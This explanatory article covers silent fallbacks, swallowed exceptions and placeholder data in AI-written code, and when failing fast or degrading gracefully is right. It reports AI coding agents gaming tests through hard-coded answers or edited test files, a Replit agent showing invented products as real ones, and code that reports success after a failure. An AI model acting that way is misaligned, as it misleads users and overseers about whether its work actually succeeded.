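# Silent fallbacks, placeholder data and swallowed exceptions in AI-written production code

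## Errors, exceptions and how AI coding tools are trained

A silent fallback is a substitute value or code path that a program uses after a failure without telling the caller or the user. For example, a shop's website might show a price of 0 because the supplier's computer did not respond. Programmers wrote silent fallbacks long before language models existed, but people who build software with AI coding tools often complain about them. They also complain about swallowed exceptions, where code catches an error but does not handle it, pass it on or report it in a way anyone can act on, and about placeholder data, which is sample or invented values used in place of real data. All three make software appear to work while part of it is broken.

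### What happens when a program fails

Programs consist largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job and hand back a result, called the return value. For example, a checkout page displays an order total by running a function that adds up the order. That function runs another to find the price of each product, and the price function contacts the supplier's service over the network. The code that runs a function is its caller, and the whole chain of callers is the call stack.

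Some mistakes, such as invalid syntax, prevent a program from starting. Others appear only while it runs. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official tutorial for the Python programming language, gives the examples of dividing by zero and adding a number to text. The syntax is valid, but the computer cannot complete the operation, so the program raises an exception, which is a signal that stops the program unless some code catches it. Every exception has a type, such as ZeroDivisionError, and usually a short message. Missing files and broken network connections also raise exceptions.

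An exception interrupts the function in which it occurs, so the remaining lines do not run and the function returns no value. The exception passes to the function's caller and, if the caller has no code to handle it, to the caller's caller. According to dev.java's *What Is an Exception*, a Java tutorial, the system that runs the program searches the call stack for a handler that fits the exception's type. If it finds none, the thread in which the error occurred ends, and if that was the main thread, the program ends too. In Python, the programmer then gets a traceback, an error message that lists the lines of code the exception passed through. The crash is unpleasant for the user, but the traceback helps whoever has to fix the fault.

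A programmer can handle an exception anywhere along the chain using what most languages call *try* and *catch* (*except* in Python). The code that might fail goes in the try part. If it runs without an exception, the program skips the except part. If an exception occurs, the program abandons the rest of the try part and checks the exception's type against the type named after *except*. If they match, the program runs the except part and continues with the code after it; otherwise, the exception continues outward.

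What a handler catches depends on its position in the call chain and the exception types it names. It covers every function that the try block calls, directly or indirectly, so a handler high in the chain can catch failures in code that its author never looked at. In Python, a handler for *Exception* catches almost everything, including errors caused by mistyped names. The Python tutorial therefore recommends naming types as specifically as possible and letting unexpected exceptions propagate. Its usual pattern for a catch-all handler is to log the exception and then raise it again, so that the caller can handle it too.

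A handler can also return a default value, such as a number or an empty list, in place of the result that the function failed to produce.

### One function, written twice

Take a function that reads a product's price from a supplier's service. The short version, in Python, lets errors through.

```python
def get_price(product_id):
    reply = supplier.fetch(product_id)
    return reply["price"]
```

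The second line contacts the service, and the third picks the price out of the reply. If the price is 12.50, the caller receives 12.50. If the service is down, *fetch* raises an exception, *get_price* stops without returning a value, and the exception travels to the checkout code, so the customer can't buy the product at a price the shop never set. The checkout code may catch the exception and show "price unavailable". If it doesn't, the customer gets an error page and the shop's programmers get a traceback that points to the line that failed.

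The longer version catches everything and returns 0.

```python
def get_price(product_id):
    try:
        reply = supplier.fetch(product_id)
        return reply["price"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

While the service works, the two versions behave identically. When it fails, the longer version returns 0, the same value it would return for a free sample, so the calling code cannot detect the failure. That code adds 0 to the order total, and the page displays a total that is too low.

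If the supplier renames the field "price" to "unit_price", the problem won't end by itself as an outage would. The short version raises an exception at the first request, with the missing field's name in the message. The longer version prices every product in the catalogue at 0 until somebody notices.

### Tests, mocks and continuous integration

Programmers look for such faults with automated tests. A unit test runs one small piece of code, often a single function, on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. An integration test runs several parts together, for instance the whole checkout against a trial copy of the supplier's service. Real services are slow and sometimes offline, so unit tests often replace them with a mock, a stand-in that gives a fixed answer. A mock supplier might always give a price of 12.50, and the test would check that *get_price* returns it. Both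 versions of *get_price* pass that test because this mock never fails. If the mock were left in the live shop, its fixed price would be placeholder data.

Most teams run their tests automatically. *Continuous integration*, by DORA, a research programme on how software teams work, describes a practice in which every commit (a saved change to the code) triggers a build of the software and a series of automated tests. When a test fails, the whole team stops other work to fix the problem immediately, so work continues only while the tests pass.

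### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results over many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model responds with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a final message to the user. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. A single user request can involve hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model produces a final message, for example that it has added the file the user wanted.

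Suppose the agent writes *get_price* with the wrong field name. When it runs the program, the output contains a traceback that ends with the missing field. The traceback becomes part of the model's next input, and the model responds with an edit. The edit might correct the field name, or it might wrap the lines in *try* and return 0. Either edit removes the traceback from the next run, but only the correction passes a test that expects 12.50.

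*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), on the practice of building software largely by instructing a model in ordinary language, distinguishes test runs that return only pass or fail from those that also report runtime errors and which tests failed. It also warns that models often write unreliable tests for their own code, which can misdirect later revisions. The loop that Bolin describes has no separate step for comparing the finished code with what the user wanted, so that comparison is left to the tests and the people who read the code.

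### How developers train coding models

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its output by some measure. Developers of coding models use several measures in turn, starting with imitation. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training data came from the public internet, from datasets both open and private, and from other models, which produced synthetic examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then practises the same kind of prediction on selected examples of requests and good responses. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a code model fine-tuned on nearly as much text as it was pre-trained on.

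Large developers publish few details of these later stages, but Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents every stage applied to an openly available base model. The fine-tuning set holds about nine million examples from 17 public datasets. Ordinary code and recorded sessions of coding agents make up about 15% of the examples but 35% of the text that the model learned to reproduce, because coding sessions run long. Several of the datasets contain responses from other language models, so models that learn by imitating existing code now also imitate code written by earlier AI systems.

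Preference ratings give a different measure. People compare a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the first model's training. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms to make these comparisons, among other tasks. Chang and colleagues used an existing reward model and collected no new ratings. OpenAI (2025) said it trained codex-1, the model behind an early version of Codex, on real coding tasks to write code that mirrors human style and matches the preferences of people who review proposed changes, and to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

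Accounts of training often place preference ratings straight after imitation, but the order varies. Chang and colleagues put them last because a learned reward is especially easy for a model to exploit, and a late stage limits the model's exposure to it. For code, ratings also tend to be secondary to a more direct measure, whether the program works. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code wherever tests or a compiler can check it, and keeping preference rewards for secondary goals such as the quality of the reasoning. It traces rewards based on running code through a series of systems that began with CodeRL in 2022.

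A test-based reward scores a model's code during training by whether it passes automated tests. The reward is used in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the most advanced coding models as being trained this way on tasks from real software projects, where passing the tests counts as solving the task.

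The first coding stage in *Rufus-Air* is a simple example of the procedure. The model received 29,405 programming problems and made 64 attempts at each one sampled for training. A program extracted the final block of code from each attempt, ran it in an isolated environment against up to 50 tests, and scored it 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. Training compared each attempt with the average for the same problem, so the model learned nothing from a problem on which every attempt got the same score. Chang and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model had solved in all four of its trial attempts. The model's first-try success rate on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, rose from 68.6% to 75.9%.

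A later stage trained the model as an agent on about 4,000 tasks, which included changes from public software projects. The agent could only run commands, and it ran tens to hundreds of them per task. The environment loaded and ran the tests only after the agent had finished, again for a score of 1 or 0, and no person or model judged the steps along the way.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares all-or-nothing, or binary, reward with pass-rate reward. If a program passes *k* of a problem's *K* tests, the pass-rate reward is *k*/*K*, while the binary reward is 1 if *k* equals *K* and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine tests out of ten therefore gets a pass-rate reward of 0.9 and a binary reward of 0. Under both rules, code that runs after a failure affects the score only if a test causes that failure. If every test of *get_price* uses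 a supplier that always responds, both versions of the function get full marks. Researchers and programmers disagree over how much test-based reward contributes to silent fallbacks, as opposed to imitation, ratings or users' instructions.

### Test gaming

Test gaming means satisfying the tests without doing the task they were meant to check. Suppose the only test of *get_price* asks for product A17 and expects 12.50. This function passes:

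```python
def get_price(product_id):
    if product_id == "A17":
        return 12.50
```

It never contacts the supplier, and it returns nothing useful for any other product. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing coding benchmarks, classes this kind of code as input special-casing and recommends changing the input slightly to expose it. Asking for A18 would be enough here. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applies a broader rule to coding tasks, which covers any way of passing without solving the task, including writing the tests' answers into the code.

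Intent is hard to infer from code, so some researchers use tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. *EPISTEME* (2026) uses 206 tasks from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose makers altered the tests to contradict the written description of the function. A program that follows the description will fail at least one test, so the agent should report the faulty test. An agent that passes every test has either changed the test file or written code to fit the faulty test.

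Developers define "cheating" differently, so published rates need careful reading. Anthropic counts episodes in which a model looks for answers, reference solutions or hidden tests outside its task materials. Across a large family of coding environments used in training, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Claude Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models. These figures would not include the A17 function, because it copies its answer from a test the model was allowed to see.

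## The forms that hidden failure takes in code

The longer version of *get_price* is harder to fault because it returns the right price whenever the supplier's service responds. The defect is in what it returns when the service doesn't respond. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which presents a checklist and scanner for AI-written code, calls the property it lacks failure truthfulness. A system has this property if its observable outputs accurately represent whether it has succeeded or failed internally.

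Being failure-truthful is separate from being correct. The longer *get_price* is correct while the service works, but it is not failure-truthful when the service fails. The short version with a mistyped field name is never correct, but it is failure-truthful because every call raises an exception that names the missing field. If the supplier switched from pounds to euros without renaming the field, both versions would return a wrong price and have no failure to report.

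Seven forms of hidden failure recur in published examples of AI-written code. Coding standards warned against several of them long before language models wrote software.

### Catching everything and carrying on

The plainest form is an exception handler with nothing in it. Suppose the shop updates its prices every night:

```python
for product in catalogue:
    try:
        update_price(product)
    except Exception:
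        pass
```

In Python, *pass* means "do nothing". If the update fails for 300 of 5,000 products, those 300 keep their old prices, but the loop still reaches the end and the job shows as finished. The program discards each exception with its message and traceback, so no record remains of which products failed or why.

A swallowed exception can also leave work half done. *ERR00-J. Do not suppress or ignore checked exceptions*, a Java coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, explains that the rest of the try block does not run, yet the program continues as though nothing had gone wrong. If the block reserves an item and then charges the customer, a failed charge leaves the item reserved and unpaid. According to *Swallowed Exceptions*, an entry in a catalogue of faults in AI-written code, a bare *except: pass*, with no exception type, also catches the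 signals that stop a Python program, so pressing Ctrl-C may have no effect.

The Daily WTF, a website that collects bad code, published a stranger case. A developer who relied on a language model had submitted Python that checked records for missing fields. In outline, it did this:

```python
if record.title is None:
    logger.error("Invalid title")
    try:
        raise ValueError("Missing title")
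    except ValueError:
        pass
```

The code logs the problem, raises an exception and immediately discards it. Deleting the last four lines would change nothing, and a record without a title continues through the program like a valid one. The Daily WTF guesses that the developer had told the model to raise an error if a field was missing. The code literally satisfies such a request, and a reviewer who skims it and sees *raise* may assume that bad records stop there. The team merged none of the developer's code.

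### Returning a default value

A handler that returns a default gives the caller something to work with. The longer *get_price* does this with 0. Other functions return None, Python's value for "nothing here", or an empty list:

```python
def get_reviews(product_id):
    try:
        return review_service.fetch(product_id)
    except Exception:
        return []
```

If the review service is down, the product page receives an empty list and displays "No reviews yet", so the shopper believes the product has no reviews.

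SEI advises C programmers against in-band error indicators, which signal an error through the same return value that carries valid results. One of its examples is *sprintf*, a C function that writes text and returns the number of characters written, or −1 if it fails. If a program adds up these numbers to track its position, a failure moves the position backwards, and the program may then write outside the memory meant for the text. A careful caller can test for −1 because a valid count is never negative, but a price of 0 could be real, so the caller can't tell from the value alone that something failed. In the discussion under the rule, a contributor makes the same objection to returning 0 from a function that reports sizes.

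A default value hides a failure better when it could be a real answer. `None` hides less than 0 because Python raises an exception if the checkout tries to add `None` to a total. But the exception comes late, and its traceback points to the addition instead of the supplier. An empty list hides more than `None` because looping over it raises no exception. Similarly, `False` from a function called `is_ready` may mean that the system is not ready or that the check itself failed.

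### Why a log line does not repair the default

AI-written versions of this handler often log a warning before they return:

```python
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not read the price; returning 0")
        return 0
```

The warning goes to a log file or a monitoring service, where a programmer may read it, but the checkout code still uses the 0, so the customer pays too little. By the time a programmer finds the warning the next morning, customers have already placed underpriced orders.

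SEI treats printing an exception's details and carrying on as equivalent to suppressing the exception. Under its rule, a handler must recover from the problem, pass the exception on, or raise another exception that suits the context. Asking the user for a different file name when a file is missing counts as recovery.

The programmer may not read the warning either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 silent-failure incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs and built with Claude's help. In one, a component could not find a file it needed, so it ran without its usual filter and logged the change. Nobody read that log line for five days. Some error handlers log at the "debug" level, which most live systems do not display. In a study of catastrophic failures in distributed systems, Yuan (2014) put handlers that only print a log line in the same category of trivial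 fault as empty handlers.

Logging helps the caller only if the handler then raises the exception again, as the Python tutorial recommends.

### Reporting success after a failure

Some functions perform an action, such as saving an order, and return only a status. If that status is wrong, the caller has no other information about the outcome.

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.save(order)
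    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Save failed")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

When the database rejects an order, the function still returns "ok", and the checkout page thanks the customer for an order that the shop does not have. Parris illustrates failure truthfulness with a very similar function, labelled "AI-typical", next to a "human-typical" one that lets the exception through. Parris wrote both to show the contrast, so the labels are not evidence of who writes which kind of code. That evidence comes from a separate comparison of AI-attributed and human-written files. The "human-typical" function also checks what the save operation returned and raises an exception if it returned nothing. The "AI-typical" function lacks this check, so it also returns "ok" when a save fails without an exception.

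False success does particular harm in monitoring code. Wu relied on reports from a set of checks to find failures elsewhere, but the summary counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that had crashed had the status "error", so the summary left them out and reported that every rule held. Another 67 checks passed for months without testing anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field, found none, and ran an empty string.

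### Reading a required field with a default

Code can also avoid an exception before it happens. Both of these lines read a price from the supplier's reply:

```python
price = reply["price"]
price = reply.get("price", 0)
```

As the Python Wiki explains, square brackets raise an exception if the field is missing, while *get* returns the default. A related method, *setdefault*, also writes the default into the data. Any later code that reads the price, even with square brackets, then gets a 0 that looks as if the supplier sent it.

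Python has similar tools for objects. *getattr* can read an attribute with a default, and *hasattr* tests whether the attribute exists. OpenHCS's *Respecting Codebase Architecture*, a software project's guide to the habits of AI agents, lists both among the violations that agents frequently introduce. One of its examples concerns a sequence of processing steps:

```python
if hasattr(step, "process"):
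    step.process(context)
```

Every step is supposed to have a *process* method, and the program tests for the method before calling it. If a programmer misspells the method's name in one step, the program skips that step, and whoever uses the output has no sign that it is missing. Without the test, Python would raise an exception that names the missing method.

A default is a fault for some fields but not for others. A reply with no discount can reasonably mean a discount of 0, but a reply with no price can't mean that the product is free. Needless defaults also mislead programmers. Someone who reads `reply.get("price", 0)` will conclude that some products have no price, and may write more code to handle a case that should never arise.

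### Returning early on bad input

In this form the function refuses its input and tells nobody.

```python
def add_to_order(order, product_id, quantity):
    if not product_id:
        return
    order.append((product_id, quantity))
```

Python functions return None by default, so *add_to_order* returns None whether or not it added the item. If a bug in the product page sends an empty product ID, the customer clicks "Add" and the order doesn't change. An exception here would have given the programmer the best clue to the bug, a traceback leading to the code that sent the empty ID.

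*Surface-failure-modes-explicitly*, from the same catalogue as *Swallowed Exceptions*, describes a variant in which a function returns None when its input is None, even though its callers can never pass None. The check looks like a safeguard but has no effect, and if a later change to the program made a caller pass None, the check would hide the mistake.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends standing instructions that forbid the coding model to return early on invalid input without logging or notification. They also rule out broad handlers, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks". OpenAI evidently found these habits worth correcting in its own model, although the guide does not give their frequency. A log line alone would satisfy the instruction on early returns, but the product page would still receive no information about the failure.

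### Leaving sample values in the live path

Placeholder data often enters a live program as a fallback:

```python
def get_products():
    try:
        return supplier.fetch_all()
    except Exception:
        return [{"name": "Blue mug", "price": 9.99}]
```

A made-up product with a realistic price, such as a blue mug at 9.99, may be harder to notice than a price of 0. In *Adventures in Vibe-Coding with Replit*, Jensen (2025) asked Replit's agent, which builds web applications from written requests, for a Halloween-themed shop connected to a demonstration product service. The finished page offered Pumpkin Spice Treats at $3.99 and Ghost Marshmallows at $4.99. Jensen became suspicious because the real service listed groceries such as apples and bananas. The agent had failed to connect to the service and displayed its own "fallback products" instead.

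Jensen's first prompt had asked for Halloween-themed test products, so the agent had some reason to invent them. A shopper would still have mistaken them for real goods, and Jensen did not test whether the site would accept payment. When Jensen told the agent to remove the fallback products, the page showed an error message. After several more prompts, it showed the groceries with their real prices.

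In other applications the code never contacts the real source. No operation fails, so even perfect exception handling would not reveal the problem. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *The Three Pillars of Autonomy*, Michele Catasta of Replit uses the term "painted doors" for screens that show mock data instead of database records and for buttons with no code behind them. In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of features were broken when its agent first connected them. Catasta gave no sample size, and the figure covers every kind of broken feature, so the share due to mock data is unknown. Most of Replit's customers are not programmers, and they rarely try every button and field.

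### Starting up after a failed initialisation

Programs usually load settings and open connections before they accept any work. A handler around that stage lets the program start without them.

```python
def start_shop():
    try:
        load_tax_rates()
    except Exception:
        pass
    open_for_orders()
```

If the tax rate file is damaged, the handler discards the resulting exception at startup and the shop opens anyway. If the checkout reads a missing rate as 0, it will charge no tax on any order until the next restart. No other exception occurs, and days may pass before anyone examines the accounts.

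Code sometimes hides a failure for a reasonable purpose, to keep an optional feature from stopping the whole program. *Swallowed Exceptions* gives the example of an AI agent whose startup code returns None if anything goes wrong with its memory system, with a comment explaining that memory is optional. The code therefore returns the same value whether the user never set up memory or has corrupt memory settings. The suggested correction first checks whether a settings file exists, then logs a warning for a few known errors and lets unexpected ones propagate. The calling code still receives None after a known error, so only the person who runs the agent learns of the problem. That may be enough for an optional feature.

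MITRE's *CWE-455*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, covers programs that neither exit nor change their behaviour after a security-relevant error at startup. The entry dates from 2006 and describes the problem as under-studied, with few published examples. GCVE's *Non-exit on Failed Initialization* lists a July 2026 example, a vulnerability in Amazon's AWS API MCP Server that made it possible to bypass the server's security policy after a failed start.

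### How the forms combine

A single program can contain several of these forms, and one can hide a failure that another leaves visible. Suppose the supplier renames its price field. The shop's nightly job reads the old name with *get*, which returns None, so the update function returns early. The loop finishes without raising an exception for its empty handler to catch, the job records "ok", and the shop continues to sell at the old prices.

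Deleting the handler alone changes nothing, since no exception occurs. Replacing *get* with square brackets but keeping the handler produces an exception that the handler discards. The failure becomes visible only after both changes. Parris advises reviewers to consider such patterns together, because a swallowed exception alongside a false report of success often indicates explicit concealment, whereas a single flagged line may be a deliberate choice.

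An error can also lose the information about its cause as it passes through several layers of code. In Wu's system, an evening digest failed on two consecutive days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". It failed because a backup provider's free quota had run out. The original response included that information, but three layers of code each passed on less of it, and the alert that reached Wu didn't show what to fix.

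## When code should stop and when a fallback is right

When the supplier's service fails, some programmers would have *get_price* stop at once and report the fault. Others would keep the shop open and serve the customer as well as they can with the parts of the system that still work. Both positions are older than AI coding tools.

### The case for stopping early

Code fails fast when it stops or reports an error at the point where an assumption breaks. In *Fail Fast*, Shore objects to software that automatically works around errors because it fails later in mysterious ways. The short version of *get_price* fails fast. If the price field is renamed, the longer version keeps running, and nobody may notice the problem until an accountant asks about last month's revenue.

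The blogger yegor256 (2015) argues in *Need Robust Software?* that the more fragile a program is in development, the more robust it will be in production. The post compares a file-size function that returns zero for a missing file with one that raises an exception. The two versions of *get_price* differ in nearly the same way. A crash during development delays a programmer by a few minutes and usually leads to a repair. The argument is weaker for faults that first appear in the live shop, such as a supplier's outage on a Saturday night.

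Joe Armstrong (2003), a designer of the programming language Erlang, took the case for stopping furthest in a doctoral thesis, under the phrase "let it crash". Armstrong separates exceptions from errors. An exception occurs when the running system cannot determine what to do, and an error occurs when the programmer doesn't know either. If a programmer expects that a file may be missing and knows how to proceed without it, the missing file is not an error, and the code should handle it.

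One of Armstrong's examples is a function that translates instructions into numbers for a microprocessor. The specification gives 1 for "load" and 2 for "store", and does not mention "jump". Armstrong leaves out the line a defensive programmer would add to cover any other instruction, since no number on that line would be right. If "jump" arrives, Erlang stops the process with an error message that is usually as good as one the programmer would have written.

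An Erlang program consists of many small processes, and it can let one crash because another handles the error. A worker process does the job, while a separate supervisor process watches it and restarts it if it dies. If several workers depend on one another, the supervisor restarts them all. If a programmer follows the "let it crash" slogan without adding supervisors, nothing restarts a process that crashes.

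Peters (2004) wrote in *The Zen of Python*: "Errors should never pass silently. Unless explicitly silenced." The second sentence permits silence that a programmer has chosen. A handler such as `except Exception: return 0` is explicit, but it also silences errors its author never considered. Peters also tells programmers to refuse the temptation to guess when something is ambiguous, and returning a price of 0 after an error is a guess.

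Stopping is easiest to justify in code that handles a payment ledger, the record of who has paid what. Later entries build on earlier ones, so a false balance spreads into statements, refunds and tax returns. If the program can't read a customer's balance, refusing the payment delays one customer, while inventing a balance damages records that other people will trust for years.

### The case for carrying on

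The internet was built on different advice, known as the robustness principle. According to *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, Jon Postel formulated it in 1981 for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Postel wanted network programs written by different people to work together even where they interpreted the specification differently.

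A later internet standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle*, tells programmers to handle every conceivable error and to assume that the network is full of malicious senders. If a specification lists four error codes and a fifth arrives, the software may log it but must not fail. This advice makes sense for a server that takes messages from strangers, because if a malformed message could crash it, anyone on the internet could shut it down.

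Engineers who run large websites reach a similar position by arithmetic. *Fault Tolerance in a High Volume, Distributed System* (Christensen, 2012) describes a Netflix service that depends on dozens of other services. If a request needs all *n* dependencies, and each works a fraction *a* of the time and fails independently, the request succeeds with probability *a*ⁿ. With 30 dependencies at 99.99% each, that is about 99.7%, which means three million failures in a billion requests, or more than two hours of downtime a month. If only three of the 30 were essential, the success rate would rise to 99.97%, or about 13 minutes of downtime a month.

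Engineers at Google use the rule of thumb that a service with a guaranteed availability of 99.99% needs critical dependencies that offer 99.999%. Where a dependency falls short, they recommend measures such as a cache (a stored copy of earlier answers) or graceful degradation, a designed, visible reduction in service when a component fails. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* gives the example of Google Search, which favours higher-ranked pages under heavy load, though this may make results less accurate, and recomputes the results once the load falls.

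A recommendations panel on a product page is a good case for this approach. If the service behind "Customers also bought" is down, the page can leave the panel out and the customer can still buy the product, which most shoppers would probably prefer to an error page. The Agile Admin's notes on Hystrix, Netflix's fault-tolerance library, describe a similar choice for video. If the system can't fetch the bookmark that records where a viewer stopped, it plays the film from the start. The viewer notices and skips forward, so this does little harm as long as the player doesn't save the new position over the old bookmark.

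Armstrong (2017) later sorted systems by what happens when they fail, from satellites, where failure is very expensive, through banks and telephones down to Netflix, and observed that engineers build and validate them with different technologies. A single online shop contains several of these kinds of system. Even on the same page, its ledger may need to stop on an error while its recommendations panel can use a fallback.

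### What each side concedes

Armstrong's thesis allows for fallbacks by treating a fault-tolerant system as a hierarchy of tasks. If the program can't perform the main task, a supervisor has it try progressively simpler ones, and the aim shifts from full service to protecting the system from damage. The system records the precise reason for each failure in an error log that survives a crash. Shore (2005), in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, made a smaller concession to a reader who complained about software that reported missing settings one at a time. For files that users edit, Shore would check everything first and report all the problems together, keeping the strict checks as a safeguard.

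The robustness principle has needed more revision. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, an Internet Architecture Board document, divide it into three parts. They still consider robustness to software defects and robustness to attacks necessary, but they no longer consider the third part, silently tolerating input that the specification doesn't cover, best practice in all scenarios. When existing programs accept a faulty message, nobody has a reason to fix the program that sends it. The fault becomes a de facto standard that every new program has to accommodate. For example, some widely used servers dropped an encrypted connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty field, so client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid triggering the bug.

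Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, since some engineers doubted how widely the advice applies. Their argument applies fairly well to the shop, because if *get_price* accepts replies without a price, the supplier never learns that its replies have changed.

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks for critical failures, even to keep a service running. Fallback code runs rarely and is hard to test, so its bugs can go unnoticed for years and then appear during an outage. Amazon prefers to make the main path more reliable or to let the caller handle the error, for instance by retrying.

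### Four conditions for a fallback

Together, these arguments suggest that a fallback is legitimate if someone specified it, callers can tell the substitute from a real value, operators can see when it is in use, and it is limited in time or scope.

Armstrong's microprocessor example shows why code needs a specification. If nobody has decided what should happen, the programmer has no correct behaviour to implement. The decision can also come after the practice, as it did with BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another which routes they can carry traffic on. Its rules once required a network to reset the whole connection when it received an invalid update, but many operators ignored this and treated only the affected route as withdrawn. Thomson and Schinazi recount that a later standard adopted this practice and specified what to do for each kind of error. Operators then no longer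 had to guess, and other networks could rely on the lenient behaviour.

Callers need to be able to detect a substitute value because whether it is acceptable depends on how they use it. Armstrong's preferred search function returns either "found" with the value, or "not found", so a stored value cannot be mistaken for a failure. If a price lookup returns 0 as a substitute, the caller cannot distinguish it from a real price of 0.

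The people who keep the system running need a signal that reaches them, so a log line that nobody reads isn't enough. AWS counts how often its programs retry failed requests and sets alarms for when the rate climbs, because frequent retries may mean that something has broken behind a service that still appears to work.

An outage at Amazon around 2001 shows why a fallback needs a limit. The retail website displayed shipping speeds from a cache on each web server, and if a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website and the fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database, went down. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds. The programmers had added the fallback deliberately,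 and it returned correct data, but nothing limited how many servers could use it at once.

Time limits on fallbacks also matter. Thomson and Schinazi accept temporary workarounds where software is slow to update, and suggest documenting the plan for removing them.

### A price of 0 and a stale price

The longer *get_price* meets none of the four conditions. No one at the shop decided to give products away during an outage, the checkout can't distinguish the 0 from a real price, no operator receives a signal, and nothing ends the fallback while the fault lasts.

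Here is a fallback that does better. It keeps the last price the supplier sent and labels it as old:

```python
def get_price(product_id):
    try:
        reply = supplier.fetch(product_id)
    except SupplierUnavailable:
        saved = cache.get(product_id)
        if saved is None or saved.age > ONE_HOUR:
            raise
        metrics.count("stale_price_used")
        return Price(saved.amount, stale=True)
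    price = reply["price"]
    cache.save(product_id, price)
    return Price(price, stale=False)
```

If the service is down, the function looks for a saved price less than an hour old. If it finds one, it returns that price marked as stale and adds to a count that can trigger an alarm. If not, *raise* passes on the original exception. The handler catches only one type of exception, and only from the call to the supplier, so a renamed price field still produces a traceback on the first request.

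The first condition can't be met in code, because someone responsible for the shop has to decide to honour an hour-old price. A seller of gold coins might decide not to. The label also lets each caller choose how to handle the old price. A product listing can show it with a note, while the checkout might reject it. Unlike Amazon's shipping-speed fallback, this one moves work away from the struggling service. It will still run rarely, so AWS's advice to exercise an essential fallback as often as possible in production applies.

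### Karpathy's complaint

Andrej Karpathy (2025), an early OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in October that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He added that exceptions are a normal part of healthy development, and posted a parody function that takes excessive precautions to divide one number by another. One user replied that recent models would catch unexpected values and substitute fake ones so that a function could never fail.

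Karpathy made a related complaint that month in *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He had written nanochat, a codebase for training a small chatbot, largely by hand. He said coding models were "way too over-defensive" and kept adding try-catch statements as if they were writing a production system. He knew and accepted the assumptions behind his code, so the additions only made it longer and more complicated.

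Needless handlers and silent fallbacks are different faults. A handler for an exception that should never occur clutters the code, but it hides an error only if that assumption turns out to be wrong.

Both remarks are one expert's impressions of 2025 models and are not supported by any count. In June 2026 Karpathy wrote of Claude Fable 5, in a passage on Simon Willison's weblog, that working software increasingly "comes out on a tap", but the passage does not mention exceptions.

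### Defensive code at the boundary

Karpathy ran his code on his own data, and he would see any traceback. Much production code has neither advantage. It takes forms from customers, files from partners and replies from other companies' services. The case for defensive code is strong at these system boundaries, because the sender may be careless or hostile and the program's developers can't correct the sender's software.

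Checking at the boundary also removes the need to check everywhere else. On Coding Style's *fail early fail loudly* (2008) recommends validating a request in full when it arrives, including required fields and acceptable ranges, then writing the remaining code to assume it is valid. In the shop, *get_price* is at a boundary because it handles a reply from the supplier. It should check that the price exists, is a number and isn't negative. The function that adds up the order is inside the boundary, so it can add the prices without its own handler.

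Defensive code of this kind rejects bad input and reports the rejection to someone, though not always to the sender. Thomson and Schinazi note that a server that answers every unauthenticated message with an error may help attackers flood others with traffic, so it might have to discard such messages without replying. The server can still count them for its operators. For security checks, developers must also decide whether to allow or refuse an action when the check itself has failed.

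Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) advocate handling exceptions "as early as appropriate" in *CATCHALL*, which presents a system that helps language models write exception handlers for Android apps. They argue that catching an exception where it occurs lets the program continue or end safely, and keeps the error handling beside the code it concerns.

The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* takes the opposite view of large layered systems. A function that copies a file between machines should not keep retrying for an hour to hide a network fault. Each layer should carefully define its failure conditions and fail when they occur.

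The two positions are compatible if catching an exception and choosing a substitute are separate steps. *get_price* is the right place to turn a network timeout into a clear "supplier unavailable" error, because the fault is easiest to identify there. What should happen next depends on what the price is for, so the caller should decide. A catalogue page can print "price unavailable" and carry on, but the checkout must stop. If *get_price* returns 0 instead, both callers get the same substitute and neither can choose its own response.

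### Choosing without knowing the invariants

An invariant is a condition that a program's authors rely on always being true, for instance that every product in the catalogue has a price. If a shop has that invariant, the code should crash when a price is missing. If the shop sells some items with "price on request", a missing price is ordinary and the code should use a default. A programmer can't tell which case applies from the line that reads the price.

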